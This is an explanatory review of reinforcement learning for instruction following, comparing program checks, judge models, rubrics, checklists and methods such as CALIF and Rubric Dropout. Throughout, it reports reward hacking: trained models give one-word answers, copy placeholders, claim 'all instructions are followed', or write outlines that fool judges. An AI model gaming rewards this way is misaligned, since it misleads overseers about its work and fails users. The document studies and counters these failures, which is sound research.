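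The pretrained models did best on IFBench, probably because they wrote out their reasoning before answering and had five times as much room for it. But Qwen, which scored 53.7% on IFBench, scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers. A low score was expected because the model had never had instruction tuning, but it shows that a model can evidently pass more than half of IFBench and still be almost useless in conversation.

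Pyatkin and colleagues also tested which features of the training data help:

- Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than with up to three, even though no test prompt had more than three.
- Training on one range of values and testing on another, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then 1 to 20, lowered the score. A wider range that included the test values did as well as the exact test range, and often better.
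- Leaving out all length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores most. Leaving out capitalisation or format constraints hardly mattered.
- Adding conversations in which the user asks for a rewrite raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 45.9% to 54.8% on IFBench's single messages. Training only on such conversations lowered it to 34.7%.

Variety in the training instructions therefore matters more than similarity to the test, though similarity still matters somewhat. A model trained on limits of 30 sentences doesn't automatically keep to a limit of ten, which suggests that part of what it learns is specific to the values it has seen.

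The training that produced these gains also lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores in maths, knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 2.3 points. GPT-4.1 judged how well each answer served the request without its constraints, and rated the model from before the training higher. In one example, a user asked how a flower shop should set its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words and several keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold type and did not address the pricing problem.

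Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a reward model trained on human preferences. An answer that passed at least one check gained 1 point if its quality score was above 7 and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, only 4.5 points above the model's starting score. The two runs also differed in length and batch size, so the correction may not explain the whole drop in IFBench.

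### Adding a judge for tone and content

Programs can't check whether a tone is calm, so Peng and colleagues combined them with a judge in VerIF. Programs check length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B checks all the other constraints in a single pass. The programs together give one score and the model gives another, each 1 if the answer meets every constraint checked and 0 if not. The reward is the average of the two scores. A calm notice that misses its length requirement at 168 words would get 0.5.

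The training data has 22,000 prompts with 6.2 constraints each on average, made by back-translation. More than three quarters of the constraints are semantic. VerIF raised the task-level pass rate on IFEval from 68.4% to 84.5% for a version of Tülu 3 that had only instruction tuning. It also helped on tests unlike its training data. For example, the score on SysBench, which measures how well models follow system prompts, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%, although the training had no system prompts.

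Peng and colleagues then removed parts of the reward:

| Reward | IFEval | Third turn of a conversation (Multi-IF) | Mixed constraints (CFBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Programs and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Judge for semantic constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

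When programs supplied the only reward, the model scored lower on CFBench than before training. It was no better than the others on IFEval, even though IFEval contains only constraints that programs can check. The result shows that training on word counts and keywords won't teach a model the other constraints that come with them. Programs might still make good rewards on other datasets, since part of the reason for the poor result is that they didn't check most of the constraints in this one.

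IF-RLVR lowered its model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to about 22, while VerIF raised its model's score from 7.9 to 22.0. These results are less different than they look, because VerIF began with a model that had no preference training and had a lot to gain. VerIF slightly lowered the score of a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 16.6 to 15.5.

The judge ran on eight dedicated GPUs and took up about 80% of the time in each training step. A 7B judge trained to imitate it ran on one GPU and did nearly as well, with 80.0% on IFEval and 70% on CFBench. Using a judge also adds a new risk, since the model may learn to get high scores from it without following the instructions.

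### High scores and empty answers

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues tested directly whether meeting constraints lowers response quality. They gave frontier models IFBench's requests with and without the constraints, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how well each answer served the request. Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models answered well when given the request alone, so the worse answers weren't due to weaker models. Adding the constraint lowered quality, most of all for the models with the highest constraint scores. The most extreme example was DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply of five bare numbers.

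The pattern may also help explain why the leading Claude models trailed by more than 20 points on the IFBench leaderboard in May. IFBench scores only whether a response meets the constraints, so a model that puts the request ahead of the constraints will lose points.

Training is a likely cause, but comparing different companies' models can't establish it. The Olmo 3 models allow a closer comparison because their developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. According to *Olmo 3*, the reinforcement learning used 30,000 to 38,000 prompts from the IF-RLVR data. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. Reinforcement learning also trained the models on maths and coding, so the checks aren't the only possible cause.

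Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *LIFT* when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain and sampled its answers every ten steps. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, it was 18 words. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and received full reward. A steadily rising reward, like the one *Rufus-Air* reports, is therefore weak evidence that training is going well unless somebody also reads the answers.

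Shorter answers probably also explain some of the apparent generalisation to unfamiliar constraints. After the same training, the model's IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, although it had never seen those constraint types. But a very short answer meets many constraints on repetition, so a model that learns to write less can meet them without having practised them. In IF-RLVR, the largest gain on IFBench was on constraints about words, where Tülu went from 7.0% to 48.1%. Yoon and colleagues found that constraints of this type also had the largest loss of quality, along with much shorter answers.

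### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify the missing part. Let *x* be the request, *C* the constraints and *y* an answer. The aim is an answer that is probable given both:

P(*y* | *x*, *C*) = P(*C* | *y*, *x*) × P(*y* | *x*) / P(*C* | *x*)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

log P(*C* | *y*, *x*) + log P(*y* | *x*)

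The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraints, which is what the programs check. The second measures how plausible the answer is as a response to the request alone, and nothing in the reward corresponds to it. "China" and a good chapter may score equally well on the first term, but "China" scores very badly on the second.

The derivation shows what is missing, but it doesn't prove that adding it will improve answers. P(*y* | *x*) is an ideal distribution that nobody has. The practical substitute is the model from before the training, and an answer to which that model assigns a high probability isn't necessarily good. The KL penalty already pulls the trained model towards the old one in a similar way, but Yoon and colleagues set it very low (β = 0.001), as is common in this work.

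To measure the second term, they show the old model the request without its constraints and average the log-probability of the answer's tokens:

ℓ(*y*) = (1/|*y*|) Σₜ log π₀(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where |*y*| is the number of tokens. Adding a reward for high ℓ sounds like the obvious remedy, but it failed. The model learned to repeat itself, since a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared several times.

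Their method, CALIF, rewards answers whose ℓ falls within a range. Before training, the old model writes one answer with the constraints and one without. The ℓ of the first sets the lower bound ℓ₀, and the ℓ of the second sets the upper bound ℓ₁. If *r* is the share of checks passed, the new reward is

- *r* if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- *r* + 0.1 if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the answer passes at least one check
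- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Suppose the bounds for the tenant notice are −1.6 and −1.0. A proper notice that passes every check and has an ℓ of −1.3 gets a reward of 1.1, while a jumble of suitable words with an ℓ of −5 gets 1.0. "Bottled water" written 65 times is 130 words long and passes all four checks, but it is so predictable that its ℓ might be −0.2, and it gets no reward. The sensible notice of 168 words gets 0.85, less than the jumble.

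Even a bonus of 0.1 matters once all the answers in a group pass, because it is then the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by σ makes it count as much as the difference between passing and failing. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues criticize this amplification, but it is useful here.

The table shows what each part of CALIF does for Qwen3 1.7B on IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

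| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality | ℓ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and a direct reward for ℓ | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

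An ℓ of −1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of 22% per token, and −5.91 to 0.3%. Answers get shorter without the lower bound and longer without the upper one. Strengthening the KL penalty to β = 0.05 also brought quality back to 3.98, but left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, hardly better than with no training.

### How much of the gain survives

Yoon and colleagues ran the full comparison on five setups: Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with thinking on and off, and Tülu 3 8B after DPO. On average, IF-RLVR raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64%, with quality at 4.59. Its gain was about 43% of IF-RLVR's, which is roughly the share of that gain these models could make without giving worse answers.

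They also used three rubric benchmarks, where judges grade semantic constraints as well as checkable ones. CALIF beat the untrained model in 40 of 45 comparisons, and IF-RLVR in 14. The comparisons aren't independent, because several of the nine measures overlap. The table shows two of these measures, the task-level pass rate on AdvancedIF's single complex requests and ComplexBench's score for whether answers are useful and factually correct.

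| Model | AdvancedIF: before | IF-RLVR | CALIF | Usefulness: before | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.1 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, thinking | 23.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 54.9 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.9 | 29.0 | 34.1 | 60.3 | 52.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 41.1 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 27.7 | 28.4 | 32.9 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 58.6 |

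IF-RLVR made answers less useful in all five setups, though only slightly for the 4B model with thinking on. CALIF kept usefulness about the same and raised AdvancedIF scores by one to five points, a modest gain for 95,000 training prompts. Even the best of these models fails more than half of AdvancedIF's requests.

*IFDECORATOR* adds a judge to the program checks and gives no reward unless the judge finds that the answer does what the user wanted. It measures hacking with trap prompts, such as a request for a blog title in double angle brackets, where a model can pass the program check by copying the placeholder "title". With program checks alone, a 7B model took the shortcut in up to 66% of the traps during training, and a KL penalty didn't prevent hacking. The judge cut the hacking rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A model trained without the judge scored higher on IFEval, at 90.0% against 83.7%,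 so choosing between the two by that benchmark would mean picking the worse one.

Goldstein and colleagues turn the content itself into constraints, such as requiring one section of a document to cover the origins of a tournament. The model trained this way kept writing answers of about 400 to 500 words, but it gained only 0.8 points on IFBench and 0.9 on AdvancedIF. The method therefore prevented the collapse but taught the model little that carried over to other tests.

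CALIF has the advantage of needing no judge. When Yoon and colleagues replaced its bonus with one from a 30B judge, quality was higher for both models they tried, but constraint satisfaction was two to three points lower. Developers who can run a judge may reasonably prefer that trade-off.

### Is the loss real, and could models avoid it?

The quality scores come from judge models, which have their own biases. The judges are prompted to rate depth and creativity, so they will mark down an answer that is short because the constraint required it. Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings. Judge bias hardly matters for the worst answers, which are obviously bad. When one user asked what a piece of code does, with no word used more than five times, the IF-RLVR model replied "config". The fall in median answer length to 18 words in Goldstein and colleagues' run is also clear without a judge.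 Judge bias matters more for moderate differences, such as whether CALIF's 4.59 is really as good as the 4.51 before training.

A better objection is that some constraints make a good answer hard to write. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Any summary that follows this rule will be poor, and a user who sets it has presumably accepted that. If models trained with IF-RLVR write worse answers only because they obey such constraints more often, the lower quality results from the user's own instructions.

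This can't be the full explanation, because IF-RLVR also lowered quality by 1.26 points on average on prompts where the model already met the constraints before training. The earlier answers to those prompts show that the model could meet the constraints without that loss of quality. For the code question, the earlier model had given a clear explanation that passed the check and scored 7 out of 10. Under CALIF, quality on such prompts didn't change.

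On prompts that went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points under IF-RLVR and 0.28 under CALIF. This comparison is weaker because CALIF fixed fewer prompts, probably the easier ones, so some of IF-RLVR's larger loss may have been unavoidable. The manager needs answers that both meet the constraints and serve the request well, so it would help to know what share do both, which can't be worked out from separate averages.

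Model size is a more serious limit. All the matched comparisons between IF-RLVR and CALIF used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model might find a good answer that passes, where a small one finds only "config", but it might also find subtler shortcuts. *IFDECORATOR* trained a 32B model and raised its IFEval score from 79.5% to 87.4% with no loss of general ability, but it used the judge throughout, so the result doesn't show what the checks would have done alone. The only evidence on frontier models is the pattern on IFBench. Yoon and colleagues note that models from DeepSeek and NVIDIA trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following fit that pattern, which suggests that size doesn't remove the problem.

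## Rewards from rubrics and checklists

A judge model with a rubric can catch faults that a program misses, such as a notice that was meant to offer water but says "Bottled water is on sale at the corner shop". With the judge's verdicts as the reward, developers can train a model on any instruction that someone can turn into yes/no questions. However, the model may learn to write responses that convince the judge but don't do what the user wanted.

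### Turning verdicts into a reward

Each prompt gets its own criteria, usually written by another model. The model in training answers the prompt several times, and the judge marks each criterion *k* as met (*g*ₖ = 1) or unmet (*g*ₖ = 0). With a weight *w*ₖ for each criterion, the usual reward is

R = Σₖ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σₖ *w*ₖ

Some rubrics also subtract points for faults. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric for an introduction to reinforcement learning that gives 3 points for a clear structure and 6 for explaining the key elements, but subtracts 7 for confusing two of them. An answer that does all three gets a score of (3 + 6 − 7) / 9, or about 0.22.

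Developers can instead use an all-or-nothing reward, as with program checks. The table compares the GRPO advantages of four notices under both rewards, with the manager's five constraints as equally weighted criteria.

| Notice's faults | Fractional reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Offers no water | 0.8 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
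| Too long, names the plumber | 0.6 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Too long, names the plumber, sounds alarmed | 0.4 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |

The fractional reward makes the second notice more probable, even though the manager would have to correct it, while the all-or-nothing reward makes it less probable. But without the first notice, every all-or-nothing reward would be zero, and GRPO would have no training signal.

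Zhou, Li and colleagues make good answers more common early in training by showing the model some of the criteria while it writes, then gradually removing them. They tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 23.4 to 52.0, and using this method instead raised it to 56.4.

### Checklists from likely failures

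For *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 requests from real chats. Because a model that turns a request directly into a checklist may just repeat the request's wording, they had four small models answer each request, then asked Qwen2.5 72B to list the ways an answer could fail. Each item was a yes/no question with a weight from 0 to 100. They compared the two kinds of checklist by hand for 50 requests, and preferred the one based on sample answers in 56% of cases and the direct one in 38%.

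The 72B model then scored both answers in each pair from 0 to 100 on every question, 25 times per question. The researchers averaged these scores and, where a program could check the item, included its result in the average. They kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one question and used them to train Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with DPO.

The table compares this with other feedback on the same requests. The IFEval and FollowBench columns show how often an answer met every constraint, and the InFoBench column shows the share of criteria met. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge preferred the answer over GPT-4's.

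| Feedback | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| Example answers from the 72B model | 64.1 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| 72B judge with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

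The last two rows are the most informative because both use the same judge. Checklists added eight points on InFoBench and five on FollowBench. Programs contributed little to these gains, since the FollowBench score was still 73.8% without them. On FollowBench, the pass rate for constraints on content rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, more than it did for constraints on format or style. Strict IFEval scores hardly changed.

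The paper's title is a little too broad. Training on Skywork produced a much better score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat (44.8 against 36.2). Skywork also predicts people's preferences between finished answers better than the checklists do, yet training on it lowered the FollowBench score. So how well a reward predicts these preferences is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a maximum-weight item to every checklist to check whether the answer addressed the request directly and suited its context. Like CALIF's bonus, this item represents the response quality that the other checks leave out.

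### Training the judge as well

In November 2025, He and colleagues introduced the training method RIFL alongside AdvancedIF. They used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the rubric writer, the judge and the model to improve, training it separately for each role.

The rubric writer learned from thousands of rubrics written by experts. On new prompts, its criteria matched the experts' with an F1 score of 0.790, up from 0.639 before training. If it missed expert criteria as often as it added ones the experts had not listed, its rubrics still lacked about one in five of the experts' criteria.

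The judge first learned from experts' verdicts and written reasons on about 5,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on another 14,000 prompts then rewarded it for the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its agreement with people, again measured by F1 score, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second, about the same as o3-mini's.

Training with an all-or-nothing reward from this judge raised Maverick's average on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%. The largest gain was on system prompts, from 42.4% to 51.5%. Its MultiChallenge score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, a difference of about eight conversations out of 273, which could be chance. Its IFEval score stayed at 90%. Because o3-mini graded AdvancedIF and played no part in the training, the gain there can't come only from learning to score well with the training judge. But writers hired through the same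 company produced both the training prompts and the benchmark, so the model had trained on requests similar to those in the test.

He and colleagues also report average scores of 53.6% with a fractional reward and 55.7% with an equal mix of fractional and all-or-nothing rewards. The reported scores contain at least one error, because the mixed reward's three category scores average 52.8%, not 55.7%. The fractional reward's scores for single requests (49.8%) and carried context (64.4%) may also be swapped, since every other model in the study did better on single requests. The all-or-nothing reward did best either way, but it isn't clear which of the other two came second.

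One proposed explanation for why the all-or-nothing reward works better than the fractional reward is that the judge's mistakes distort the fractional reward more. This seems backwards, because with five criteria, one wrong verdict changes a fractional reward by 0.2 but can change an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0. The other explanation, that the all-or-nothing reward matches how AdvancedIF scores answers, is more convincing.

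### A thousand complex examples

Surge AI trained Qwen3 4B on 1,000 examples in the style of its ComplexConstraints benchmark, using a judge model to assign rewards. The first row shows the share of rubric criteria passed on similar examples held out from training. The other rows show task-level pass rates.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples | 57.9 | 73.4 |
| AdvancedIF, all | 28.2 | 36.6 |
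| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5 | 34.9 |
| MultiChallenge, all | 41.1 | 51.2 |
| MultiChallenge, keeping to an earlier rule | 23.6 | 45.7 |

On the held-back examples, the trained 4B model nearly matched Qwen3 235B, which scored 73.9%. Its behaviour also changed noticeably. When asked to fill a restaurant schedule, the original model wrote "NEED COVERAGE" for every shift, while the trained model produced a full schedule and flagged only the shifts that nobody could cover.

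All the training examples were single messages, but the model also improved at conversations. Surge AI argues that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they come from one message or several. That is plausible, and it would help developers because single messages are cheaper to write than conversations.

The company has a commercial interest in this result, wrote the held-back examples, and helped Meta build AdvancedIF. MultiChallenge is better evidence because Scale AI, a competitor, runs it. But the published breakdown leaves out MultiChallenge's editing tasks, which have been harder to improve. The experiment also had no comparison with training on 1,000 simpler examples, so it shows that this data helped a small model but not that the data's complexity was the reason.

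### Answers that vouch for themselves

A judge reads the whole answer, including any claims about the answer itself. In early RIFL runs, the model learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge sometimes accepted them as true.

One prompt asked for an invitation to a child's dragon party with only five exclamation marks. A model trained with the original Maverick as judge wrote the invitation, added a muddled count of the exclamation marks, and then rewrote the invitation several times. A model trained with the improved judge wrote one clean invitation. He and colleagues rightly present this as the better result, but the invitation has ten exclamation marks. Training with the improved judge had discouraged the trick but had not taught the model to keep to the limit.

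Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses in a judge. They trained Qwen3 4B on VerIF's instruction-following data and added 0.5 to the ordinary reward whenever an answer had a certain feature. In one run the feature was self-praise, and in others it was particular words, a fixed layout or a phrase of blessing. Because they recorded the ordinary reward separately, they could see when the model began to get the bonus with answers that scored worse on the ordinary reward.

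The model began to exploit the bonus for particular words at about step 116, the bonus for layout at step 301 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. It never exploited the bonus for blessings. The timing seems to depend on whether good answers already contain the feature. In the first 60 steps, answers with the favoured words were about as likely to be good as other answers, while answers that praised themselves had about half the odds of being good. A short trial run could therefore miss a weakness that the model exploits later.

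Training with no weakness planted in the judge raised the model's IFBench score from 31.7% to 33.3%. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 23.7%. Programs grade IFBench, so the drop reflects a real loss in instruction following. But the size of the bonus was artificial, and the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary judges have weaknesses this large.

In October 2026, *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) reported an unplanned case in which an answer scored highly without doing what the question asked. The researchers trained a model on science questions, first on example answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then with rubric rewards from Qwen3 32B. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the trained model described one without giving it, stated that its answer was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric, and received full marks. A model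 trained by another method supplied actual formulas and received 0.648.

After 600 steps, the first model's average score was 0.830. A keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for claims about their own correctness or compliance. The researchers had the same judge regrade those answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text. The average fell to 0.422. It fell to 0.404 when they also removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading or only asked for content.

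The model may have picked up the habit from the larger model's examples, because the larger model's prompt told it to maximise the rubric score. But removing that instruction led the model to exploit the rubric in a different way, by writing outlines such as "Provide a quantitative example". One of these outlines scored 30 out of 30. Regrading the outlines lowered the run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

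The fall from 0.83 to 0.42 comes from one long run and probably isn't typical of rubric training. With the same recipe, a 3B model scored 0.682 and a 7B model scored 0.815 on held-out questions when GPT-4o-mini graded every answer with similar precautions. The original judge also marked the whole rubric in one pass without giving reasons, the setup Pan and colleagues found least reliable.

### Correct verdicts and worse answers

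In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS 120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, the study measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The panel can be wrong, but it agrees with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other.

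The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size, which the tenant notice can illustrate:

- The answer meets part of a criterion. The notice gives the date of the shutoff but not the hours, and the judge accepts it as giving both.
- The judge fills in something unstated. The notice says that the work "should take the morning", and the judge credits it with a finishing time.
- The answer covers the right topic but doesn't do what the criterion requires, like the line about water at the corner shop.

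The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in almost the same proportions.

Even when the judge applied the rubric well, answers could get worse. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when the panel had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so longer answers had more chances to score points.

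Rubrics for instruction following may be less vulnerable to this. The manager's rubric includes a word limit and two bans, and a padded notice would break the limit. But many requests have no length limit, and a rubric taken only from their stated constraints would not penalise padding.

### How well the defences work

A better judge is the best-supported defence. It greatly reduced wrong credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, and training raised Maverick's agreement with people to o3-mini's level. But errors remained in both cases, and a strong judge is expensive when it grades every practice answer.

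Extra criteria are easy to add. He and colleagues added two to every rubric, one for whether the response was free of artifacts such as long self-evaluation and one for whether its last sentence was complete. When they left these out, the model wrote five jokes for a kindergarten class and added a note after each on how the joke met the requirements. They say the additions fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a comparison of examples. Such criteria also work only against tricks that somebody has already noticed, so a ban on self-praise wouldn't have caught the outlines.

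Asking for evidence is more general, because an empty claim and an outline both lack the required content. In the October regrading, the stricter prompt accounted for nearly all of the fall in score, and checking the quotations added little. But Wang, Shi and colleagues used this method to measure the damage, not to train a model. A model trained that way might learn to write sentences that make good quotations. Evidence that a notice has a calm tone or omits a contractor's name is also harder to quote, because both depend on the whole notice.

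*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes which criteria count and leaves the judge unchanged. At each training step, it randomly removes 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt, so no shortcut is rewarded every time. If two criteria require nearly the same thing, independent removal at 50% eliminates both only a quarter of the time, so a second version removes similar criteria together.

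GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3 8B's answers to science questions during training. These scores come from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded Qwen's answers to new questions.

| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 | Fall from best score to step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 |
| 30% of criteria removed | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 |
| 50% of criteria removed | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 |

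Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point, around step 200, would have produced a better model than training for 600 steps with dropout. On medical questions, a 50% dropout rate improved the later average by only two points. Yang, Guo and colleagues did not test the method on instruction following, where it could clash with an all-or-nothing reward. For example, if dropout removed the criterion that banned the contractor's name, a notice that named the contractor could get full marks.

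The obvious way to tell when to stop training is to have a stronger judge grade the model's outputs occasionally. Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs without access to the ordinary reward. It found the start of reward hacking in all six of their runs where hacking occurred, with an average error of 20 steps. However, the judge in each of those runs had only one planted weakness, while real judges have several at once.

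### Can a rubric capture nuance?

Developers like rubrics because they seem to make rewards as reliable as those from program checks available for instructions that programs can't assess. This works only if the rubric describes the nuance, the judge recognises it in an answer, and someone other than that judge can see the improvement.

A rubric can contain detailed criteria. For the tenant who has dialysis at home, a criterion could say, "Tells the manager separately that this tenant needs early warning, and keeps the tenant's health out of the notice." For the water rule, the rubric's writer could work out in advance how the condition applies and ask whether the notice offers water to the café but not to the shoe shop, so that the judge only has to read the result.

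Models write most training rubrics, which is a problem because a model that overlooks the dialysis when it writes the notice may also overlook it when it writes the criteria. Sample answers can reveal failures that the rubric writer had not thought of, unless every sample misses the same thing. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics for medical and research questions lacked the fine detail of expert-written ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked or a vague one lets a wrong answer pass.

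Evidence on whether judges recognise nuance is mixed. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts agreed with 90.3% of judges' rubric-based evaluations of creative writing and reports. The experts reviewed the judges' scores and reasons instead of grading independently, which probably made agreement more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues' three kinds of error are more worrying, because judging whether a response follows nuanced instructions requires noticing when half of a requirement is missing, or the difference between mentioning water and offering it.

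Some gains do hold under a different grader, as RIFL's did under o3-mini. In Zhou, Li and colleagues' tests, ordinary rubric training raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 71.0% to 75.1% on IFEval. It added 2.5 points on IFBench, which could be chance, and their own method gave the stronger Qwen3 30B only 0.2 points there. Both tests use programs instead of a judge to check answers, so they can rule out that a model has only learned to please the judge. But they contain almost none of the implied and conditional instructions that rubrics are supposed to help with. A more direct test would have people write the criteria for such instructions and grade answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.
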